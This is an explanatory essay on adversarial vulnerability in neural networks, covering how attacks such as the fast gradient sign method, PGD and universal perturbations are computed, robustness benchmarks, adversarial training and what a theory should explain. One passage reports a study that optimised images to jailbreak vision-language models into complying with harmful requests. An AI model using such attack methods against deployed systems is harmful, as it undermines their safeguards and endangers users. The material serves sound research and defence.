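# What a scientific theory of deep learning should explain about adversarial vulnerability

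## What is an adversarial example, and how is vulnerability measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. In the standard illustration, an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but names a different animal once a faint pattern of noise, computed for that photograph and that network, is added. A person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Other kinds of models and data also have adversarial examples, but most of the theory concerns neural networks that classify images.

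Christian Szegedy and six colleagues found the effect in deep networks in 2013. They took trained networks that recognised objects well in new photographs and used optimisation to search for small changes to the pixels that would raise the prediction error. They had expected a network that generalises well to ignore such changes, because a tiny change to the pixels cannot turn one object into another. Instead, they could change the predictions almost at will with alterations that nobody could see. The same altered image also often fooled networks that had a different architecture or were trained on a different part of the data, so the errors were hard to dismiss as accidents of one training run. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), calls this the most interesting thing to come out of the revival of neural networks.

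*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defines such a theory as one that characterises important properties and statistics of a neural network's training process, internal representations, final weights and performance. Vulnerability to tiny changes in the input is a striking feature of that performance, and researchers still disagree about why trained networks have it.

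### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier receives an input x, which is a list of d numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and each number is a brightness between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class from these numbers, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are tied. To change the network's answer, an attacker has to move the input across this boundary.

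The input gradient is a list of d derivatives, one for each input number. Each derivative gives the rate at which a score (or some other output) changes as that number changes, so the gradient shows how to change the input to raise or lower that output. Training a network also uses derivatives, computed by an algorithm called backpropagation, but they are taken with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, while the data stay fixed. An attacker uses the same algorithm but fixes the weights and differentiates with respect to the input.

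Whether a change counts as slight depends on how its size is measured. The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. One change can be larger than another in the L2 norm but smaller in the L-infinity norm. For example, shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L-infinity norm of 0.031. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives a smaller L2 norm of 1 but a larger L-infinity norm, also 1, which is the largest possible.

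The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the L-infinity budget by how computers store images. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to differences that small. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is eight times that size but still hard to notice. Neither norm measures what people perceive. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends the norms on the narrower ground that they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

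### The definition

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), by Philipp Petersen and Jakob Zech, gives a careful definition for two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Let h be the trained classifier. Let g be the "ground truth", a function that stands for how a person would label any picture whatever, with the extra value 0 for pictures that show neither class. Then x′ is an adversarial example to x if

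- x′ lies within the budget of x;
- g gives x and x′ the same label, and that label is not 0;
- h is right about x and wrong about x′.

The condition on g excludes pictures altered so much that they really show something else. Nobody has g in experiments, so Zhao uses a simpler test that is common in practice, comparing the model's answer on x′ with the label of the original x. This test works only if the budget is too small for the right answer to change. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5 it would fail completely, because an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. How small the budget must be also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and people could still read the altered digits easily.

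An adversarial example can be more than an ordinary mistake, as a case constructed by Petersen and Zech shows. Suppose that all natural inputs lie on a horizontal line through the origin of a plane, and that the true label is 1 to the right of the origin and −1 to the left. The ideal decision boundary is vertical. A classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin, tilted only one degree from the horizontal, can still label every natural input correctly. But if an input one unit from the origin is shifted vertically by 0.02 toward this boundary, the classifier's answer changes while the true label, which depends only on left and right, does not. Perfect accuracy on natural data therefore does not rule out adversarial examples, because they may lie where natural data never do.

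### Ordinary risk and robust risk

A loss ℓ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The ordinary risk of a classifier is its average loss over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution:

ordinary risk = E[ ℓ(x, y) ]

where y is the correct label of x and E stands for the average. Robust risk replaces the loss at x by the worst loss anywhere within the budget:

robust risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y) ]

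Since δ = 0 is among the permitted changes, robust risk can never be lower than ordinary risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ordinary risk is the error rate, and robust risk is the share of inputs that an ideal attacker could get misclassified, including those the model already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is one minus this share. Even for the most robust classifiers of photographs, it is well below accuracy on unaltered inputs.

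Robust risk takes the worst case around each input but still averages across inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255 therefore does not measure how vulnerable the most easily attacked inputs are. Some of the failures might need nearly the whole budget, while others might need only a hundredth of it.

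### A linear score, worked through

The arithmetic behind the effect is easiest to see in a model that computes a single linear score. The model multiplies each of its 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. In this example, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each input by at most 8/255.

A change of δᵢ to input i moves the score by wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight. The attacker does best by using the full budget on every input and choosing each sign to match the sign of the weight (or to oppose it, to push the score down). Every product then has the same sign, and the total movement is

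3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin toss decide each sign. The changes are just as large, but about half of the products are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. For independent terms the variances add, so the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of terms:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The ratio of the two is 3,072/√3,072 = √3,072, or about 55. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity size and the same L2 length, and differ only in whether their signs match those of the weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance that signs chosen by coin toss move the score even half as far as the worst perturbation is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

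The gap between the worst movement and the random one widens with the number of inputs. If the budget and the average size of the weights stay the same, the worst movement grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, while the random one grows only with the square root of that number. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio of the worst movement to the random one is about 388.

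Whether a movement of 0.96 flips the answer depends on the size of the original score. Suppose the signs of the weights are random and the picture is mid-grey, with every input at 0.5. The score is then typically about 0.28 in size, and changing each input by between two and three steps of 1/255 is enough to reverse its sign. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives the general rule for random linear scores: reversing the sign takes an L2 change on the order of the input's length divided by √d. For the grey picture, that change is 0.5, which is less than 2% of the input's length of 27.7.

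Training gives larger scores on real data, but larger scores need not protect a classifier against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the test digits, and 99% after the researchers applied the worst perturbation within a budget of 0.25. They argued that linear behaviour is also the main cause of vulnerability in deep networks, which Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin disputed in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016).

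### How attacks search, and what their failure proves

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, because the gradient changes with the input. But over a short distance the loss is roughly linear in the input, so an attacker can use the gradient as if it were a linear model's weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step. It adds ε to each input value where the derivative of the loss is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. On a deeper network for the same handwritten digits, with ε again at 0.25, the method produced an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

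Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, takes a small step that increases the loss, and pulls back any coordinate that has left the permitted range. It then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process. After tens of steps, the attacker checks the model's answer and may try again from another starting point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the search from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with none far above the rest. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that the search might have missed isolated perturbations with much higher loss.

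To measure robust accuracy, experimenters count an image as robust if every attack they tried on it failed. A stronger attack might still succeed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four different attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. One reason was that when a network is extremely confident, the usual loss is so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. For one such network, Croce and Hein divided all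 the scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and the same attack became far more successful.

Later work improved on AutoAttack too. AutoAttack became the standard test of *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models whose organisers also invite attacks tailored to particular defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) then combined attacks automatically and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences in that ranking.

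A lower bound on robust accuracy needs a proof, called a certificate. The simplest kind uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For the linear score with 3,072 weights, measured against L-infinity changes, that factor is the sum of the weights' sizes, 30.72. An input that scores 1 is therefore safe at a budget of 8/255, because no permitted change can move the score by more than about 0.96. For a deep network, the obvious bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. As Petersen and Zech note, this product grows exponentially with depth, usually far beyond how much the network actually magnifies changes near real inputs. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the accuracy that certificates can prove and the accuracy measured under the attacks tried so far, and the gap can be wide.

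### Training against the attack

If ordinary training lowers the average loss on the data as they come, the natural remedy is to lower the average loss on the data as an attacker would alter them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. The quantity in the brackets, averaged, is robust risk, so a network that brought it close to zero would resist every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

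In practice, adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. For each batch of training examples, it runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the perturbed inputs with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Each update changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs new perturbations. This takes a lot of computation, since ten attack steps per batch add ten gradient computations to every weight update.

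Training on random noise takes much less computation than training on adversarial examples, but it hardly works, and the linear score explains why. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits, using an early form of adversarial training that mixed clean examples with examples altered by their one-step method. Adversarial training cut the error rate under that one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on inputs with random changes within the same size limit still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise.

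The guarantee in the min-max problem holds only if the inner maximisation finds the true worst case, and no practical attack is certain to find it. A network trained against a weak attack may resist only that attack and few others, so it needs to be tested against stronger attacks than the one used in training.

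## Which observations must a theory account for?

Almost any theory can accommodate the fact that trained networks make errors on slightly altered inputs. Some details are harder to accommodate, such as the fact that the same alteration often causes errors in a second network, or that random alterations of the same size cause few errors. Theories of vulnerability differ mainly in which of these details they predict.

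Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give a convenient starting list. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and they name six phenomena:

- Adversarial examples exist for essentially all neural networks.
- The perturbations look like unstructured, high-frequency noise, in which brightness jumps from one pixel to the next.
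- Perturbations transfer between networks trained independently.
- Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.
- Adversarially trained networks are easier for people to interpret.
- A network trained on adversarial images with the wrong labels can still learn to label ordinary images correctly.

Gorton and Lewis drew up this list in support of one explanation, which they think could explain all six items. The list omits two findings that are very important to other theories. Random noise has to be far larger than a worst-case perturbation to cause the same errors, and a single fixed perturbation can fool a network on most images. The items on transfer, interpretability and the appearance of perturbations also need qualifying.

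### Standard networks fail almost completely

Several of the RobustBench tables published on PyPI include an ordinarily trained network for comparison. For CIFAR-10, this is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network that labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% under attack with either an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. The test set has 10,000 images, so 0.00% means that the network labeled none of them correctly under attack.

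This result also holds for larger pictures and more classes. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.52% of the test photographs in ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Under attack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, it classifies none correctly.

Adversarial examples can also occur in models trained without fixed class labels. OpenAI's CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". Stanislav Fort showed in 2021 that CLIP has adversarial examples.

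The distance from an image to the decision boundary is more informative than a robust accuracy of zero, which does not show how much of the budget the attacks needed. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this distance for two ResNet architectures on CIFAR-10, each with and without adversarial training. The training method affected the distance much more than the architecture or the accuracy on unaltered images did. Two architectures from the same family are limited evidence that architecture hardly matters, but the result is consistent with the zeros in the RobustBench tables.

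### Random noise has to be much larger

In their original 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on a small network that classified handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, left the digits barely readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

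In *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied how the gap grows with the number of inputs. They restricted the attacker to combinations of m random directions in the d-dimensional input space and measured the distance to the nearest error. On networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this distance was close to √(d/m) times the unrestricted worst-case distance. An attacker limited to a random hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long. With a single random direction, the formula gives √d, as in the worked example of a linear score.

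Paiton and colleagues found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated, like small holes that a random step almost always misses. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested something similar. Paiton's group took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the classification, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions.

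The decision boundary stayed close throughout. Its distance grew slowly and smoothly, mostly over the first few directions, and for the standard network the perturbations became visible only beyond the fiftieth. A purely linear classifier with ten classes could not behave like this. Ignoring limits on pixel values, the same search would end after at most nine directions, because there are only nine differences between the correct class's weights and those of the other classes, and a change orthogonal to all nine does not change the prediction.

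It is less certain how close the boundary is between the 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of these directions and reported that the boundary was mostly close there too. But they counted only combinations for which the boundary lay within the permitted range of pixel values. For the standard network, this left as few as 40% of the sampled combinations, and the boundary may well be far away in the omitted ones. Fifty directions are also a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images. The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, since dozens of independent directions can lead to a nearby error even though a random direction in the whole space almost never does.

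### What perturbations and gradients look like

On a standard network, a magnified adversarial perturbation usually looks like coloured static, with no resemblance to the class the network then predicts. Gorton and Lewis describe the pattern as high-frequency, and cite among their sources a 2019 paper by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. But Sharma and colleagues restricted attacks to chosen frequencies and found that smooth, low-frequency perturbations also worked. Defended ImageNet networks, which had resisted ordinary attacks, were about as vulnerable to these as undefended networks were, although people could see the changes at the budget used, 16/255. A theory should therefore treat static as what an unrestricted attack tends to find on a standard network, not as a property of every successful perturbation.

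*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as an image. The gradient looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks its largest values followed the outlines and other visible parts of the object. The same held for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

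Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a similar difference deeper inside the network. They recorded the activations that a target photograph produced in the last layer before the class scores. Then they started from an unrelated picture, or from noise, and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. With a robust network, the adjusted picture came to resemble the target photograph. With a standard network it did not, so two pictures can produce nearly the same activations in that layer even when a person sees nothing in common between them.

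Whether a network's gradients look meaningful is judged by eye, and meaningful-looking gradients need not be specific to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks made robust by averaging predictions over many noisy copies of the input. A theory should therefore explain the link between robustness and the appearance of gradients, whichever method produced the robustness.

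The link is also far from complete. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a test that starts from pure noise and changes the pixels until the network is more than 90% confident in a chosen class, such as horse. The resulting images still looked like noise for a standard CIFAR-10 network and for one with a robust accuracy of 43.21%. At 60.04%, a dog and a horse were recognisable, and at 71.07%, a dog, a horse and a deer were. For the remaining classes, even the most robust of these four networks was confident about images in which a person would recognise nothing.

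*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) raises a further objection. It argues that a network can resist small perturbations without sorting images as people do. The study used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, including both convolutional networks and transformers, and 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench. If the paper is right, the fifth item on Gorton and Lewis's list should claim only that robust networks have gradients and internal units that people find easier to interpret, not that these networks have human concepts.

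### When perturbations transfer, and when they do not

Goodfellow and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples transfer between quite different kinds of networks. They made adversarial digits against a deep network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, which computes linear scores, and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored example. On the digits that fooled the deep network, the softmax classifier repeated the deep network's wrong answer 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0%.

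Much of that difference arises because the RBF network made fewer errors. Among the digits that both the deep network and the other model got wrong, agreement rises to 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. Two models picking at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. The models therefore often made the same mistakes on the altered digits, which a shared tendency to fail would not explain by itself.

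Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the digits altered to fool an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those altered to fool the adversarially trained one.

On ImageNet, much depends on what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted perturbations transferred easily between large networks. Targeted perturbations made against a single network still caused errors elsewhere, but almost never the intended one. The agreement on wrong answers that Goodfellow and colleagues saw among ten digits thus does not carry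 over in any simple way to a thousand kinds of object. (Perturbations made against several networks at once did better.)

More recent work has found cases where transfer fails almost entirely. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied models that take an image and text and reply in text. They optimised images to make these models comply with harmful requests, and tested them across more than 40 openly available models. The images worked on the models they were optimised against, whether one model or several at once, but had little or no effect on others, even when the models shared the same image-processing part or the same language model. Partial transfer appeared only between near-copies, such as two stages in the training of one model.

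Attacks on image classifiers can also fail to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that perturb a classifier's internal activations instead of its input pixels. These attacks were as successful as ordinary ones against the network under attack, but they did not transfer. The paper also reports attacks on vision-language models that did transfer, so such models are not generally immune to transfer, despite the earlier failure. The third item on the list, "Perturbations transfer", is therefore true of most untargeted attacks on the inputs of image classifiers but can't be assumed to hold in general, and a theory has to predict the exceptions too.

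### One perturbation for most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked whether one perturbation could work for all images. Their method tries a single candidate perturbation on each image in a training set. Whenever the candidate fails to change the network's answer, the method adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks the total back to the permitted size. It goes through the set repeatedly until the perturbation changes the network's answer on a large enough share of the images.

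"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10 brightness steps out of 255. Adding it to the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to compute it, changed the answer on 77.8% of them for VGG-19, the most resistant network, and on 93.3% and 93.7% for the two most easily fooled. For ResNet-152, the deepest of the six, it changed 84.0%. These percentages include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are not quite error rates.

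The perturbation for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the answers of each of the other five networks, although it had not been fitted to those networks or to the test images. A few of the 1,000 classes accounted for a large share of the labels given to the altered images.

Gorton and Lewis mention universal perturbations as a type of attack but do not list them among the phenomena to be explained. A theory should account for them too, because showing that each image, taken separately, is close to some boundary does not explain why moving in the same direction crosses the boundary from thousands of unrelated photographs.

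### Adversarial training helps but does not cure

The best entries in the RobustBench tables on PyPI, whose newest models date from 2024, are these:

| Images and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.57 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.94 |
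| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% is a very large WideResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). It misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 1,997. These are the best results, and typical ones are lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found an average robust accuracy of 53.44% across the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity ranking.

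The best CIFAR-10 result RobustBench lists for 2019 is 59.53%, so the record rose by 14 points in five years. The ImageNet record roughly doubled, from 29.22% in 2019 to 59.68% for a model dated December 2023. When Bunzel examined the CIFAR-10 ranking in July 2026, it contained no model from after 2024. That does not prove that progress stopped, because RobustBench relies on researchers to submit their models. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reported 60.1% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a robust ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, which is close to the December 2023 result.

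Even first place on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. Bunzel ranks another network, MeanSparse, first with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the tables on PyPI rank it second with 73.10%. Somebody probably found a better attack on it, because RobustBench is meant to show the best known robust accuracy for each model.

Adversarial training improves robustness, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and measurably changes the decision boundary. In an experiment by Paiton and colleagues, it moved the boundary farther from the test images and made it flatter. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the wrong answers found near an image were spread more evenly over the other classes than in the standard network, and they were not limited to classes that a person might confuse with the image. This evenness increased most for deer and decreased for birds and ships.

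## When does an account of vulnerability count as an explanation?

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, concludes that many proposed explanations of adversarial examples fail to generalise and that the rest often conflict with each other. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar problem across deep learning, where several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour and researchers propose many of them only after seeing it. Choosing among such explanations requires some idea of what a good one should do.

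### What theorists want from a theory

Simon and colleagues, who expect a physics-like theory of how networks learn, list seven things they want from it. It should be

- fundamental, starting from a first-principles description of training;
- mathematical, making unambiguous quantitative statements;
- predictive, making claims that simple, repeatable measurements support;
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, without trying to describe every detail;
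- intuitive, offering simple insight in place of technical complexity;
- useful, giving engineers a foundation as physics does;
- humble, being solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot describe.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from linearity assumes that trained networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Under the first demand, a fundamental theory would have to derive this near-linearity from the architecture, the data and the training method. Simon and colleagues accept such assumptions as interim tools, as long as theorists eventually explain them too.

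Simon and colleagues apply the demand for prediction most strictly to scaling laws. The loss of large networks falls as a power law as network size, training data and computation increase, and many theories can account for that. They write that a decisive test is whether a theory can derive the exponents from first principles. No theory can yet do so reliably in realistic settings. The equivalent for adversarial examples would be to calculate how far a network's decision boundary lies from its test images before anyone attacks the network.

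Humility here means stating a theory's limits. Physicists teach a theory along with where it fails, so that others can rely on it elsewhere. An account of vulnerability that holds only for image classifiers, or only for very wide networks, can still be good if its proponents state that limit in advance.

### Broad theories and narrow ones

A hypothesis can fit the data closely and still be worthless. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) constructed one as a parody, using two well-known puzzles, double descent and grokking. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the number of weights grows. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but does well on new data only much later. Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded the networks' weights, counted how many were prime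 numbers, and found that the count tracked performance on new data in both cases.

This happens because neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so networks with small weights have few prime ones. In the grokking experiment, most weights start near zero and grow only later in training, as test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also have more weights to count. Acting on the theory by training networks to have more or fewer prime weights would be a waste of time.

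Jeffares and van der Schaar call this a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, meaning one tailored to a single phenomenon, with no reliable implications beyond it. They contrast it with a broad explanatory theory, which concerns a general aspect of deep learning, such as how performance changes with size. A puzzling phenomenon is then useful mainly for testing and correcting the theory. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. As they point out, we already have a perfectly accurate account of any network, namely the arithmetic that turns its inputs into outputs. A list of every multiplication that leads from the altered panda to the wrong label would contain no errors, but it wouldn't explain why other networks make the same mistake.

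Ad hoc hypotheses are also easy to patch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put this in a formula, following the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary. They give an explanation E the score

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Nobody can easily measure the complexity of a theory stated in words, but the formula still helps to identify bad repairs. Suppose a theory holds that perturbations transfer because networks learn the same patterns from their data. When a perturbation fails to transfer, its defenders could reply that those two networks must have learned different patterns. Unless they can measure the patterns independently, they have made the theory more complicated without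 ruling anything out.

Jeffares and van der Schaar aim their criticism at what they call edge cases, phenomena that challenge our intuitions but play little part in practical applications. Their examples are double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis (that a large untrained network contains a small one that would learn just as well alone). Grokking, for example, appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and to produce it elsewhere, researchers usually have to start training with much larger weights than usual.

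Ordinary networks with ordinary training are adversarially vulnerable, so in that respect the vulnerability is clearly not an edge case. But someone has to construct the inputs, so its practical importance depends on attackers, and attackers outside the laboratory need not keep their changes invisible. Cameron Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which a face-recognition network mistook a female researcher wearing plainly visible patterned glasses for a male co-author 88% of the time. Such attacks show that deliberate manipulation matters in practice, but they are weaker evidence that the tiny perturbations used in most experiments do.

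Even so, vulnerability is too common to count as an edge case like grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that outside edge cases even a narrow solution may be valuable. A method that reliably stopped attacks would be worth having as a defence even if nobody understood it, but a theory of deep learning would still need to explain why it worked.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner argues that at least some of the patterns a network responds to in adversarial examples are artefacts, meaning systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Much of the debate rests instead on the assumption that these patterns are either real patterns in the data or random noise that the network treats as a pattern.

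The Doppler effect, for example, makes the pitch of a train's horn seem to drop as the train passes. The horn itself stays the same, though a naive listener might conclude that it has changed. The apparent drop is systematic, and people who understand its cause can use it to work out the train's speed.

Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by a sum of smooth waves, and where the signal jumps abruptly, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot therefore helps locate the jump but gives the wrong height for the signal there. If Buckner is right, a pattern can likewise help a network predict labels without being a property of the objects in the pictures.

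To show that a pattern is an artefact, one has to find out how it arises. Researchers traced the faint checkerboards in pictures from early image-generating networks to the step size of one operation inside the network. They could then predict when the checkerboards would appear and reduce them by changing the operation. Buckner wants something similar for adversarial examples: a classification of the patterns that networks use, and an account of which architectures, training settings and data produce each type. He suggests that artefacts are possible, perhaps even likely, but does not identify the processing step that would produce them. The patterns could also be real features that people can't perceive. Bird plumage, for example, can carry patterns that most people can't see, because many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three.

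Buckner also recommends triangulation, a method that sociologists use when no single source of evidence is reliable. If many different learning methods find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is stronger evidence against random noise than against artefacts. Most image classifiers share convolutions or similar operations, and nearly all learn by following gradients, so the same artefact could appear in all of them. Buckner admits that researchers cannot tell what to vary if they do not know which design choices produce which patterns.

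### Proofs, correlations, interventions and predictions

Papers on adversarial examples support their theories with proofs, correlations, interventions and predictions, which differ a great deal in what they can establish.

A proof that adversarial examples exist shows only what follows from its assumptions. Petersen and Zech use a classifier with a tilted boundary to prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate on natural inputs and still extremely vulnerable. To find out whether training ever produces such a boundary, researchers have to measure the boundaries of trained networks or derive them from the training process.

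A correlation shows that two quantities vary together, as the number of primes and the test accuracy do in the parody. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, flattens it and makes the network's gradients more readable. Because all three change together, comparing networks trained with and without it can't show whether any of these changes causes another.

To show that a factor causes vulnerability, someone has to intervene on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an intervention on a supposed cause as an experimental change that can alter the effect only through that cause. Its example of an irrelevant factor is a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills don't explain why, because he would not get pregnant without them either. We should be able to use an explanation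 to work out how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different, and better explanations let us do this over a wider range of changes.

Clean interventions on neural networks are hard to design. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to make networks less linear by penalising large weights. They trained networks on handwritten digits with penalties of different strengths, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The penalty clearly changed the networks' confidence in their answers, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, and the researchers drew no conclusion about accuracy.

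But smaller weights do not make a network less linear. Halving all the weights and biases in the last layer halves every score, which lowers the network's confidence but changes none of its answers. The penalty may have done little more than this. If so, the experiment hardly tested the linear explanation.

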